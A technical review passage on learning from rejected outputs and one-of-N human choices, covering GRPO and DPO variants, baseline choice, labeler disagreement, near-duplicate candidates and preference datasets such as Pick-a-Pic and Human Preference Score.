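| Right answers only | 0 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 1 | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weights of 0.1 and −1 | 0.91 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | Group mean | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone did nearly as well as GRPO with one attempt per problem and better with 256. Training on right answers alone left the model with fewer ways to solve a problem, so extra attempts helped less. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single problem. The 5.7-point gap on MATH between training on only wrong answers and training on only right answers is better evidence.

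Zhu and colleagues explain the gap by the side effects of single updates, since rewarding one right answer pushes down other right answers, while penalizing a wrong one raises them. But the two schemes' weights differ by a constant, so on fresh samples their expected gradients are the same. (The printed losses also divide by the length of the answer, which breaks the equality and gives training on right answers an extra push towards short ones.)

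Noise may explain more of the gap. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using one of two methods. If five of its eight samples use the first method and three the second, training on right answers usually makes the first method more likely, although neither is better. Over many steps, such accidents can leave the model with only one method. Training on wrong answers would not change this model, because it gives none. This explanation fits Chung and colleagues' finding that, in small problems, low baselines led models to commit too early. It also fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability widely, fell quickly during training on right answers and stayed near its starting level during training on wrong ones.

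The model's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not when right answers were included with a weight of 0.1. The experiments used only Qwen models, which were already good at mathematics. Making a mistake less likely helps most if the next most likely answers are good, so a weaker model might gain less.

Wang and colleagues later tested a method of this kind on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different training problems. Averaged over five test sets, it solved 48.6% of problems in one attempt, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. It still had a small advantage in variety, solving 77.4% with 16 or 256 attempts, depending on the test set, compared with GRPO's 76.6%.

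The kind of mistake in a rejected output may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The paper's own method trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and uses those answers as the outputs to make less likely.

### Wrong answers and rejected answers

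Zhu and colleagues use absolute labels, so a wrong answer stays wrong whatever the other seven samples contain. They point out that rewards from a reward model are different, because developers often subtract the batch average. The same answer can then get a positive or negative weight depending on the other answers in the batch. One-of-N choices are an extreme case of this dependence.

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time, and a person who sees four answers picks a correct one whenever there is one. A group contains 3.2 correct answers on average, and the person picks one of them in 99.8% of groups. So about 2.2 of the three rejected answers, or 73%, are correct. In training only on rejected answers, most of the downward pushes would fall on correct ones. On fresh samples these pushes would still cancel on average, but with the extra noise that comes with b = 1.

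Training on human picks also has no natural stopping point. A model that trains on its mistakes stops changing once it makes none, which protects the variety in its answers. But a person has to pick one answer even when all four are correct, so the model keeps drifting by chance between equally good methods.

### Weakening the push on unlikely outputs

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, traces the squeezing effect in DPO to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns a low probability. DPO reduces the weight on pairs that contain them, but often by too little.

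Mouiche and Bahi's remedy is to multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate, g, that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

L = −log σ(β [h_chosen − g·h_rejected]), where g = σ(50·(s − 0.10)).

Here h is again the log-ratio to the reference model, and s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the rejected answer's tokens. The gate g is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1 and 0.02 when s is 0.02. The software treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and uses a lower threshold, so that a few very unlikely tokens are enough to weaken the push against the rejected answer.

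The table shows changes in average log-probability on Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH. The other methods also limit DPO's push. DPO-Shift reduces the weight of every rejected answer on the same schedule, IPO aims for a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
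| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | 14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, whole answer | +1.2 | −7.3 | 8.5 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +1.3 | −7.6 | 8.9 | −3.9 |

The gate stopped the chosen answers from losing probability, and on average they gained some in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. It also protected most of the probability of unrelated answers. However, the margin was about 40% smaller than DPO's. Mouiche and Bahi argue that a large margin is of little use if it comes from lowering the probability of every answer, which is reasonable. But Cal-DPO achieved nearly the same result without a gate, and adding one improved its chosen answers' log-probability by only about 0.5. A comparison between the gate and ordinary DPO stopped early, at a margin of 8.5, would also help.

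The evidence that the gate improves answers is weaker. The gated models won all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with win rates of 52% to 69%. But the comparisons used the same 30 prompts, so they are far from independent, and a 60% win rate on 30 prompts could easily be chance.

Before running DPO, Ren trained the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected answers would be more likely before DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a normally prepared model 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. When Mouiche and Bahi tried the same preparation, chosen answers still lost 12.2 in log-probability, but the loss for unrelated answers shrank from 27.6 to 20.3. The benefit Ren measured may therefore come from protecting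 other good answers.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes the optimizer but not the loss. At each step, the method slightly perturbs the model's output layer before computing the gradient, which discourages updates in directions where the loss curves sharply. It improved DPO on three models with up to 7 billion parameters, with little extra computation.

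### Giving the chosen output more weight

Another simple remedy is to add an ordinary imitation term for the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues tried this on the refusal data, and it prevented the fall in refusal rates. Refusal rates rose more when they instead filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. A developer who pays for human choices would have to discard at least 85% of them to filter this way, which makes the imitation term more attractive despite its smaller gain.

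The imitation term and the gate both give the chosen answer more total weight than the rejected one. If the chosen answer has weight u and the rejected answer has weight −v, the pair's update equals the policy-gradient update with baseline b = v/(u + v), apart from the step size. A gate of 0.5 gives b = 1/3, whereas ordinary DPO starts at b = 1/2. Both remedies therefore lower the baseline, though the gate does so only for pairs with an unlikely rejected answer.

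Arnal and colleagues lower the baseline for all the data in a method called asymmetric REINFORCE. They prove that, in a model with one logit per output, any baseline below the average reward of the old samples produces a model at least as good as the one that generated them. For choice labels, whose average is 1/N, this means any b below 1/N. If a developer repeats the process with new samples each time, a baseline too close to the average can eliminate a rare but excellent output early, while one far below the average is safer but slower. In their experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on reasoning tasks, a low baseline also worked better when the samples were old.

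An outside test of asymmetric REINFORCE had mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares it with GRPO on seven mathematics tests after training on stale samples. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4%, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher on MATH500 and 5 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school problems, but 4.5 points lower on the AMC competition and 4.3 points lower on AIME 2025. This could be because a low baseline brings training closer to imitating the old model's successes, which are few on hard problems. The competition sets are small, though, so the losses are uncertain.

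The sign of the baseline shift is worth checking when comparing papers on this method. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes asymmetric REINFORCE as adding a positive constant to the baseline, which would strengthen the push against failures. Arnal and colleagues recommend the opposite for old samples.

### Pulling probability back to plausible tokens

Wang and colleagues try to control where the probability taken from wrong answers goes, rather than taking less of it. Their method, Anchored Policy Optimization, lowers the probability of a wrong answer's tokens as usual. At each position, it also raises the combined probability of the reference model's top eight tokens, excluding the one in the wrong answer. Right answers get the ordinary GRPO update. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on five mathematics tests, first for one attempt and then for many.

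| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4, 71.9 | 27.7, 77.0 | 18.8, 55.1 |
| GRPO | 42.7, 70.6 | 48.7, 76.6 | 25.1, 43.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.8, 72.9 | 44.5, 75.1 | 22.0, 47.0 |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 43.6, 73.4 | 50.7, 78.1 | 25.5, 47.1 |

The method beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, and it avoided the loss in single-attempt accuracy that came with the KL penalty. It did not restore variety on Llama, whose solve rate over many attempts was still 8 points lower than before training.

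Some of the method's gain over GRPO may be due to chance. The method also multiplies the push on wrong tokens by 1.05. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, changing this factor to either 1 or 1.1 reduced single-attempt accuracy from 50.7% to 49.2%. That drop is about three quarters of the method's advantage over GRPO, and such a small adjustment is unlikely to have so large an effect.

The upward pull also has a weakness that Wang and colleagues criticize in ordinary push-downs. The pull on the logit of token k is proportional to π_k(1 − M), where M is the combined probability of the tokens in the anchor set, so a plausible token that has become very rare is barely pulled up. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it preserves the relative probabilities of the plausible tokens, but it limits how far the method can reverse a collapse.

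### Why the results differ

Zhu and colleagues drew new answers at every step, so training stopped acting on a mistake once it stopped appearing. Ren, and Mouiche and Bahi, made several passes over fixed answers, so training kept lowering the probability of rejected answers however rare they became. This difference fits the theory, but in the refusal experiment, refusals fell even though the candidates came from the starting model. When Razin and colleagues used answers that various other models had written and people had labeled, DPO made the chosen answers more likely and did not reduce refusals. Old data or data from other models can therefore be safe if the chosen and rejected answers differ clearly, and the model's own samples can be harmful if they don't.

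The labels explain more of the refusal result. Most pairs contained two refusals. An absolute label would have marked both as right, so training would not have lowered the probability of either. DPO had to separate them by features that have little to do with refusing.

The third difference is how likely the suppressed output was. A model's mistakes on fresh samples are mostly outputs it was fairly likely to produce, and pushing those down spreads probability over many alternatives. The largest collateral losses occurred in DPO on fixed data, where rejected answers had become very unlikely, and the gate helped by weakening the push on those answers. But the rejected refusals were also sampled from the model, so the harm from training against them probably came from their similarity to the chosen refusals.

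In fresh one-of-N choices, the candidates are new and fairly likely, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The labels are relative and the candidates often resemble each other, as in the refusal experiment. A developer might set b to 0 whenever the candidates in a group are very similar, so that training doesn't make any of them less likely. But the baseline would then depend on which outputs were sampled, so it would no longer cancel out of the expected update. It would add the term −∇E[b], which favors groups with a low baseline, so the model would learn to produce similar answers.

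## Evidence from people choosing among several outputs

Most of the experiments so far used programs or models instead of human judges. People take shortcuts, get tired, disagree about taste and react to whatever else is on the screen, all of which affects what a rejection means.

### OpenAI's 2019 study

Ziegler and colleagues hired labelers through Scale AI and used their four-way choices to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the style tasks, labelers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Models trained on 20,000 choices did about equally well.

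The main summarization models used 60,000 choices. The table shows how often labelers preferred the models' summaries to alternatives. In each comparison, three labelers voted on each of 1,024 texts.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| Model that imitated human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
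| Same method, 30,000 choices | 40% | 62% |
| Same method, all candidates from the original model | 64% | 65% |

The last row compares online collection, in which labelers keep judging new outputs as the model changes, with offline collection, in which they judge only the original model's outputs. Online collection won about 65% of the time for summaries but made no difference for style. (For Reddit posts, the paper's introduction gives 71% but its results table gives 64%.) The advantage is uncertain because training runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, for example, the model trained on 60,000 choices lost to the one trained on 30,000. All these models learned through a reward model, so the comparison does not test how a baseline behaves on old candidates.

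The labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, probably because the model had learned to copy. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in the human-written ones. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and found 29 accurate ones from the trained model and 6 from the original. But they thought the human-written summaries were also accurate and captured the overall message better. They suspect that labelers, who wanted to work quickly, followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Their instructions were to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying.

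Online collection made poor labels harder to notice, because labels came back within about 30 minutes and could enter training before anyone had checked the labeler's work. Ziegler and colleagues recommend collecting choices in large batches and training between batches, although the candidates then come from the current model only at the start of each round.

### What disagreement does to rejected candidates

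The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four candidates about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The paper's main text gives their agreement with the hired labelers as 38% on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix instead gives those two figures as the labelers' agreement with one another, and lists agreement between researchers and labelers as 44% on sentiment and 38% on summaries. The appendix is probably right, since it lists each kind of agreement separately with a margin of error.

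To see what these rates of agreement mean for training, suppose each group has one favorite, which each judge picks with probability q, and the remaining picks are spread evenly over the other three candidates. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1−q)²/3. For each rate of agreement, the table gives the matching q, the average weights on the candidates with b = 1/4, and the number of picks needed for a given precision, relative to the number needed when judges always pick the favorite.

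| Agreement | Favorite picked | Weight on favorite | Weight on each other candidate | Picks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 61% (researchers) | 77% | +0.52 | −0.17 | 2.1 |
| 46% (labelers, summaries) | 65% | +0.40 | −0.13 | 3.6 |
| 38% (labelers, sentiment) | 56% | +0.31 | −0.10 | 5.8 |

At the sentiment labelers' rate of agreement, the favorite is among the three rejected candidates in 44% of groups. With fresh samples, this only slows learning, because the favorite is still chosen far more than a quarter of the time. In a fixed dataset of long texts, the same text rarely appears twice, so training only lowers the probability of the rejected favorites. Larger negative weights on rejected candidates make this worse. With weights of +1 for the chosen candidate and −1 for each rejected one, the favorite's average weight falls to +0.12, while each of the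 others averages −0.71.

The same model can help distinguish carelessness from different standards. If labelers looked for the same things as the researchers but made more mistakes, the two groups should have agreed 47% of the time on sentiment and 53% on Reddit summaries. They actually agreed 44% and 38% of the time, each with a margin of 5 points. Random mistakes could explain the sentiment result, but the summary result is much lower than they would produce. The labelers apparently shared a criterion that the researchers did not, which would happen if many of them were checking for copying. Collecting more picks makes random mistakes average out, but a model trained on those picks also learns any shared shortcut more precisely.

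Ziegler and colleagues also blame the task. All four summaries may have faults, so a labeler has to weigh an inaccuracy in one against an omission in another. They suggest asking labelers to describe or correct the problems instead, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still accept each other's complaints.

Rejections are more informative when all labelers follow the same stated rule. The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers never to choose sexually explicit text. When a programming error in one run reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

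### An attempt with music

The pseudonymous writer Gwern adapted OpenAI's code to Irish folk tunes and described the results in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. From November 2019 to January 2020 he did about 23 rounds of training and rating, with roughly 7,400 ratings in total. He compared tunes in pairs instead of groups of four. In a final blind test he preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (his page says 46%). With so few comparisons, this result is consistent with either a slight deterioration or no change, but it rules out a large improvement.

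Gwern mainly suspects that he had too few ratings for the reward model to learn his taste. He also thinks the tunes in each pair were too different. OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same passage, while his tunes had nothing in common, so a single choice could reflect any of many differences. He likens pairs with a shared opening to identical twins in experiments, which allow a much smaller sample.

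Another possible cause is the script he used to reject broken tunes automatically. About 70% of the judgments in the final dataset came from this script, so the reward model may have learned to recognize faulty notation rather than good music. He also did not search systematically for good training settings. Many runs collapsed into repeating one note or phrase, and a stronger KL penalty did not prevent this.

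The failure is weak evidence about four-way choices or direct training, since Gwern used neither. His point about shared openings conflicts with the refusal experiment, in which training on very similar answers did harm. When candidates are similar, it is easier to tell what a person was choosing between, but harder to lower the probability of one without also lowering the other's. The most useful candidates would probably share most of their content and differ in one way that people care about.

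### Comparing whole groups

A better interface might collect more information in the same time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for short clips of simulated robots. It arranges the clips in a circular tree, with similar movements next to each other. The user selects two groups of clips, removes any that don't fit and says which group is better. The software turns this one judgment into as many pairwise preferences as there are clips in the larger group.

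Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong according to the simulator, compared with 12.8% for pairs. With groups, the resulting robots earned a higher average reward, 1,043 against 648, but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant. Users found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and some said it took more mental effort.

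The extra preferences are not independent, because many come from the same judgment. In simulations with a fixed number of preferences, comparing groups suggested by the software gave worse results than comparing pairs. Groups that the simulated user chose did somewhat better than pairs, though the evidence for that difference was weak. The benefit therefore seems to come from faster collection and a better choice of comparisons, and each preference may be less useful. The method also relies on people taking in many clips at a glance, which they can't do with long texts.

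### Luce's rule and near-duplicates

The softmax choice loss relies on Luce's rule, under which the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. Suppose an equally attractive blue bus starts running on the same route. Under Luce's rule, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips. In reality, the commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses.

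Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* how the same problem can reverse the ranking a model learns. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. If a group contains two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the first two get 30% of the picks each and the third gets 40%, so the softmax loss gives the minority's answer the highest reward. With one answer of each kind, the picks would split 60 to 40 and the loss would rank the answers correctly.

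Samples from one model are a hard case because the model produces its favorite kind of answer again and again. If it produces the majority's kind with probability ζ, the softmax loss ranks that kind higher only if the share of people who prefer it is above

F = (ζ − ζ^N) / (1 − ζ^N − (1−ζ)^N),

which is the average share of such answers in groups that contain both kinds. For pairs, F is always 1/2, so the majority wins. If ζ is 0.8, F is 66% for groups of four and 79% for groups of sixteen, so a 60% majority loses in both. In Xu and colleagues' simulations with these proportions, training on pairs led the model to produce the majority's kind almost always, while training on larger groups led it to produce the minority's.

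The policy gradient with choice labels also lowers the share of the majority's kind in this example, but on fresh groups of four the share stops falling at about 68%, because fewer of the majority's answers compete for the same votes as they become rarer. The final share depends on group size. With pairs, the majority's kind would take over completely, while in very large groups its share would settle at 60%, matching the population. Training on old picks lacks this correction. If the candidates keep coming from the original model, b = 0 leaves the majority's kind at 76%, while b = 1/4 lowers its share until it disappears.

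Xu and colleagues also tested a reward model on the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also served as the judge and chose one of its own answers about 70% of the time. When each group had one answer from each model, the reward model learned to prefer GPT-4's answers. When each group had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it learned to prefer GPT-3.5's. The test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs, because it used only one prompt and no human judges, and the researchers fixed the mix of answers.

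A group of four might contain three good answers of one kind and one answer of another. If 60% of people want one of the three, each of those wins 20% of the time and is rejected 80% of the time. With a baseline of b = 1/4, each gets an average weight of −0.05, while the answer preferred by the other 40% gets +0.15.

Gmail's Smart Reply, which offered three short replies to a message, provides some evidence from real users. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2019) gives an example of the near-duplicates such systems can easily suggest together: "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok". *Smart Reply* (2016) describes a test in which Google turned off the rule that kept the three suggestions different and showed the three with the highest scores. Clicks fell by about 7.5%. If people followed Luce's rule and the scores reflected each reply's appeal,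 the three highest-scoring replies should have attracted the most clicks. The scores may have been inaccurate, but competition between near-duplicates is a natural explanation.

Developers can deliberately make the candidates differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that a model's ordinary responses are too similar for choices among them to reveal what people want. The study used a sampling method that makes the responses to a prompt less similar, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Making the responses less similar reduces vote-splitting, but if it also changes how often each answer appears, the baseline no longer cancels.

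### Order, memory and fatigue

Of the Smart Reply suggestions that people used, 45% were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third. These shares don't measure position bias, because the system put its highest-scoring reply first and usually kept the third place for something different. But if position alone caused the differences, training with b = 1/3 would give the first reply an average weight of +0.12 and the third −0.13, making the model more confident in its existing ranking. Shuffling the candidates removes this effect, and Ziegler and colleagues shuffled them when comparing models.

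People comparing tunes also have to remember them. Gwern listened to about ten seconds of each tune, and if he read anything while rating, he forgot the first tune by the time the second ended. He made about 200 ratings in an hour before he needed a break. Choosing among four tunes would have been harder still, whereas four pictures can be shown together on one screen.

Even for pictures, more options may not be better. In a pilot for *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tried three formats: four images, two images, and two images with the option of declaring a tie. The format with ties produced the highest engagement and the most agreement between people. But the paper gives no figures, and people agree by chance more often with two options than with four. The result also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer images and how much from allowing ties.

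When Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute ratings from 1 to 10, labelers' standards drifted as the model changed. Choosing among candidates on the same screen avoids this drift.

### Picks made in ordinary use

People who use a generator for their own purposes know what they wanted, whereas a hired labeler has to guess. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score*, collected users' choices from a public Discord channel where a bot ran the image generator Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, received several images and could send one back for refinement. The researchers extracted 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, 94% of them among four images. Unlike JourneyDB, the dataset includes the rejected images.

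Other people correctly guessed which image a user had picked only 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guesses. A model trained on the choices did slightly better, at 43.5%. The human figure is close to the hired labelers' agreement in OpenAI's study, but here people can disagree without anyone making a mistake, because the user may have had a purpose that the prompt left out or liked a style that others don't.

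Kirstain and colleagues built a larger collection with their own web application. The collection held 968,965 judgments by 6,394 users when they described it, and researchers still train on it. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, uses a version with 851,293 pairs. Outsiders also predicted these users' judgments poorly, scoring 68.0% against 56.8% for random guesses. A prediction got half credit if only the user or only the outsider called a tie.

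The Pick-a-Pic application shows two images at a time. When the user picks one, a new image replaces the other. If the user's preferences are consistent, the image left after nine comparisons is their favorite of the ten shown, and a new image has a 1 in 11 chance of beating it. Many rejected images have therefore lost to an unusually strong one. The pairs also mix several generators and settings. For both reasons, the candidates are not independent samples from any one model, and the theory for fresh data does not apply.

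The users in both datasets selected themselves. Wu and colleagues warn that theirs represent a small group with its own taste, and that many prompts come from experienced users who have learned which phrases produce good pictures. Kirstain and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and banned those who judged too quickly. Heavy users also count for more, because people made about 150 judgments on average but could initially make up to 1,000. A model trained on all the choices learns a blend of preferences weighted towards these users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead learns separate preferences for the 631 most active users, which is possible only because the dataset records who made each choice.

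### What an ignored option means

A product log records a zero for every option the user didn't pick, whatever the reason. The user may have disliked it, found it almost as good as the winner, already picked a near-duplicate, or never seen it. Of the distinct replies that Smart Reply suggested in a day, 22% were never shown to anyone, for instance because the recipient didn't open the email. Regenerating a chatbot's answer is also ambiguous, since a user may do it out of curiosity or dissatisfaction.

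Users sometimes pick nothing, and Wu and colleagues' method finds only the cases in which someone sent an image back. This matters for the baseline even on fresh data. If the log includes every group, a constant baseline cancels as usual. If it leaves out groups without a pick, the remaining candidates are a selected sample, and subtracting b = 1/N from their labels pushes the model away from outputs that make people respond at all. For example, if 10% of images are good and a user who sees four picks a good one whenever there is one, leaving out the groups without a pick makes the average update about 21% smaller with b = 1/4. With b = 0, the omission does no harm because those groups would have added nothing to the update.

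Asking people to choose the worst output as well as the best would distinguish bad outputs from those that merely weren't picked. For part of its evaluation, *ImageReward* (2023) had people choose both the best and the worst of eight images. Together, the two choices show which image is preferred in 13 of the 28 pairs, compared with 7 for the best alone. A training loss could then penalize only the worst image and not the six that were picked as neither.

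Wu and colleagues also avoided treating every rejected image as bad, but in a different way. They used their trained model to score new images and labeled one as bad only if it scored clearly lower than the others for the same prompt. They then trained Stable Diffusion to produce these bad images when the prompt began with "Weird image", and steered it away from that phrase when generating pictures for users. Training therefore never directly lowered the probability of a bad image. A majority of a five-person panel preferred the adapted model's picture for 72 of 100 prompts. The gains were largest where the original picture had obvious defects, such as distorted limbs, and small where it was already good.
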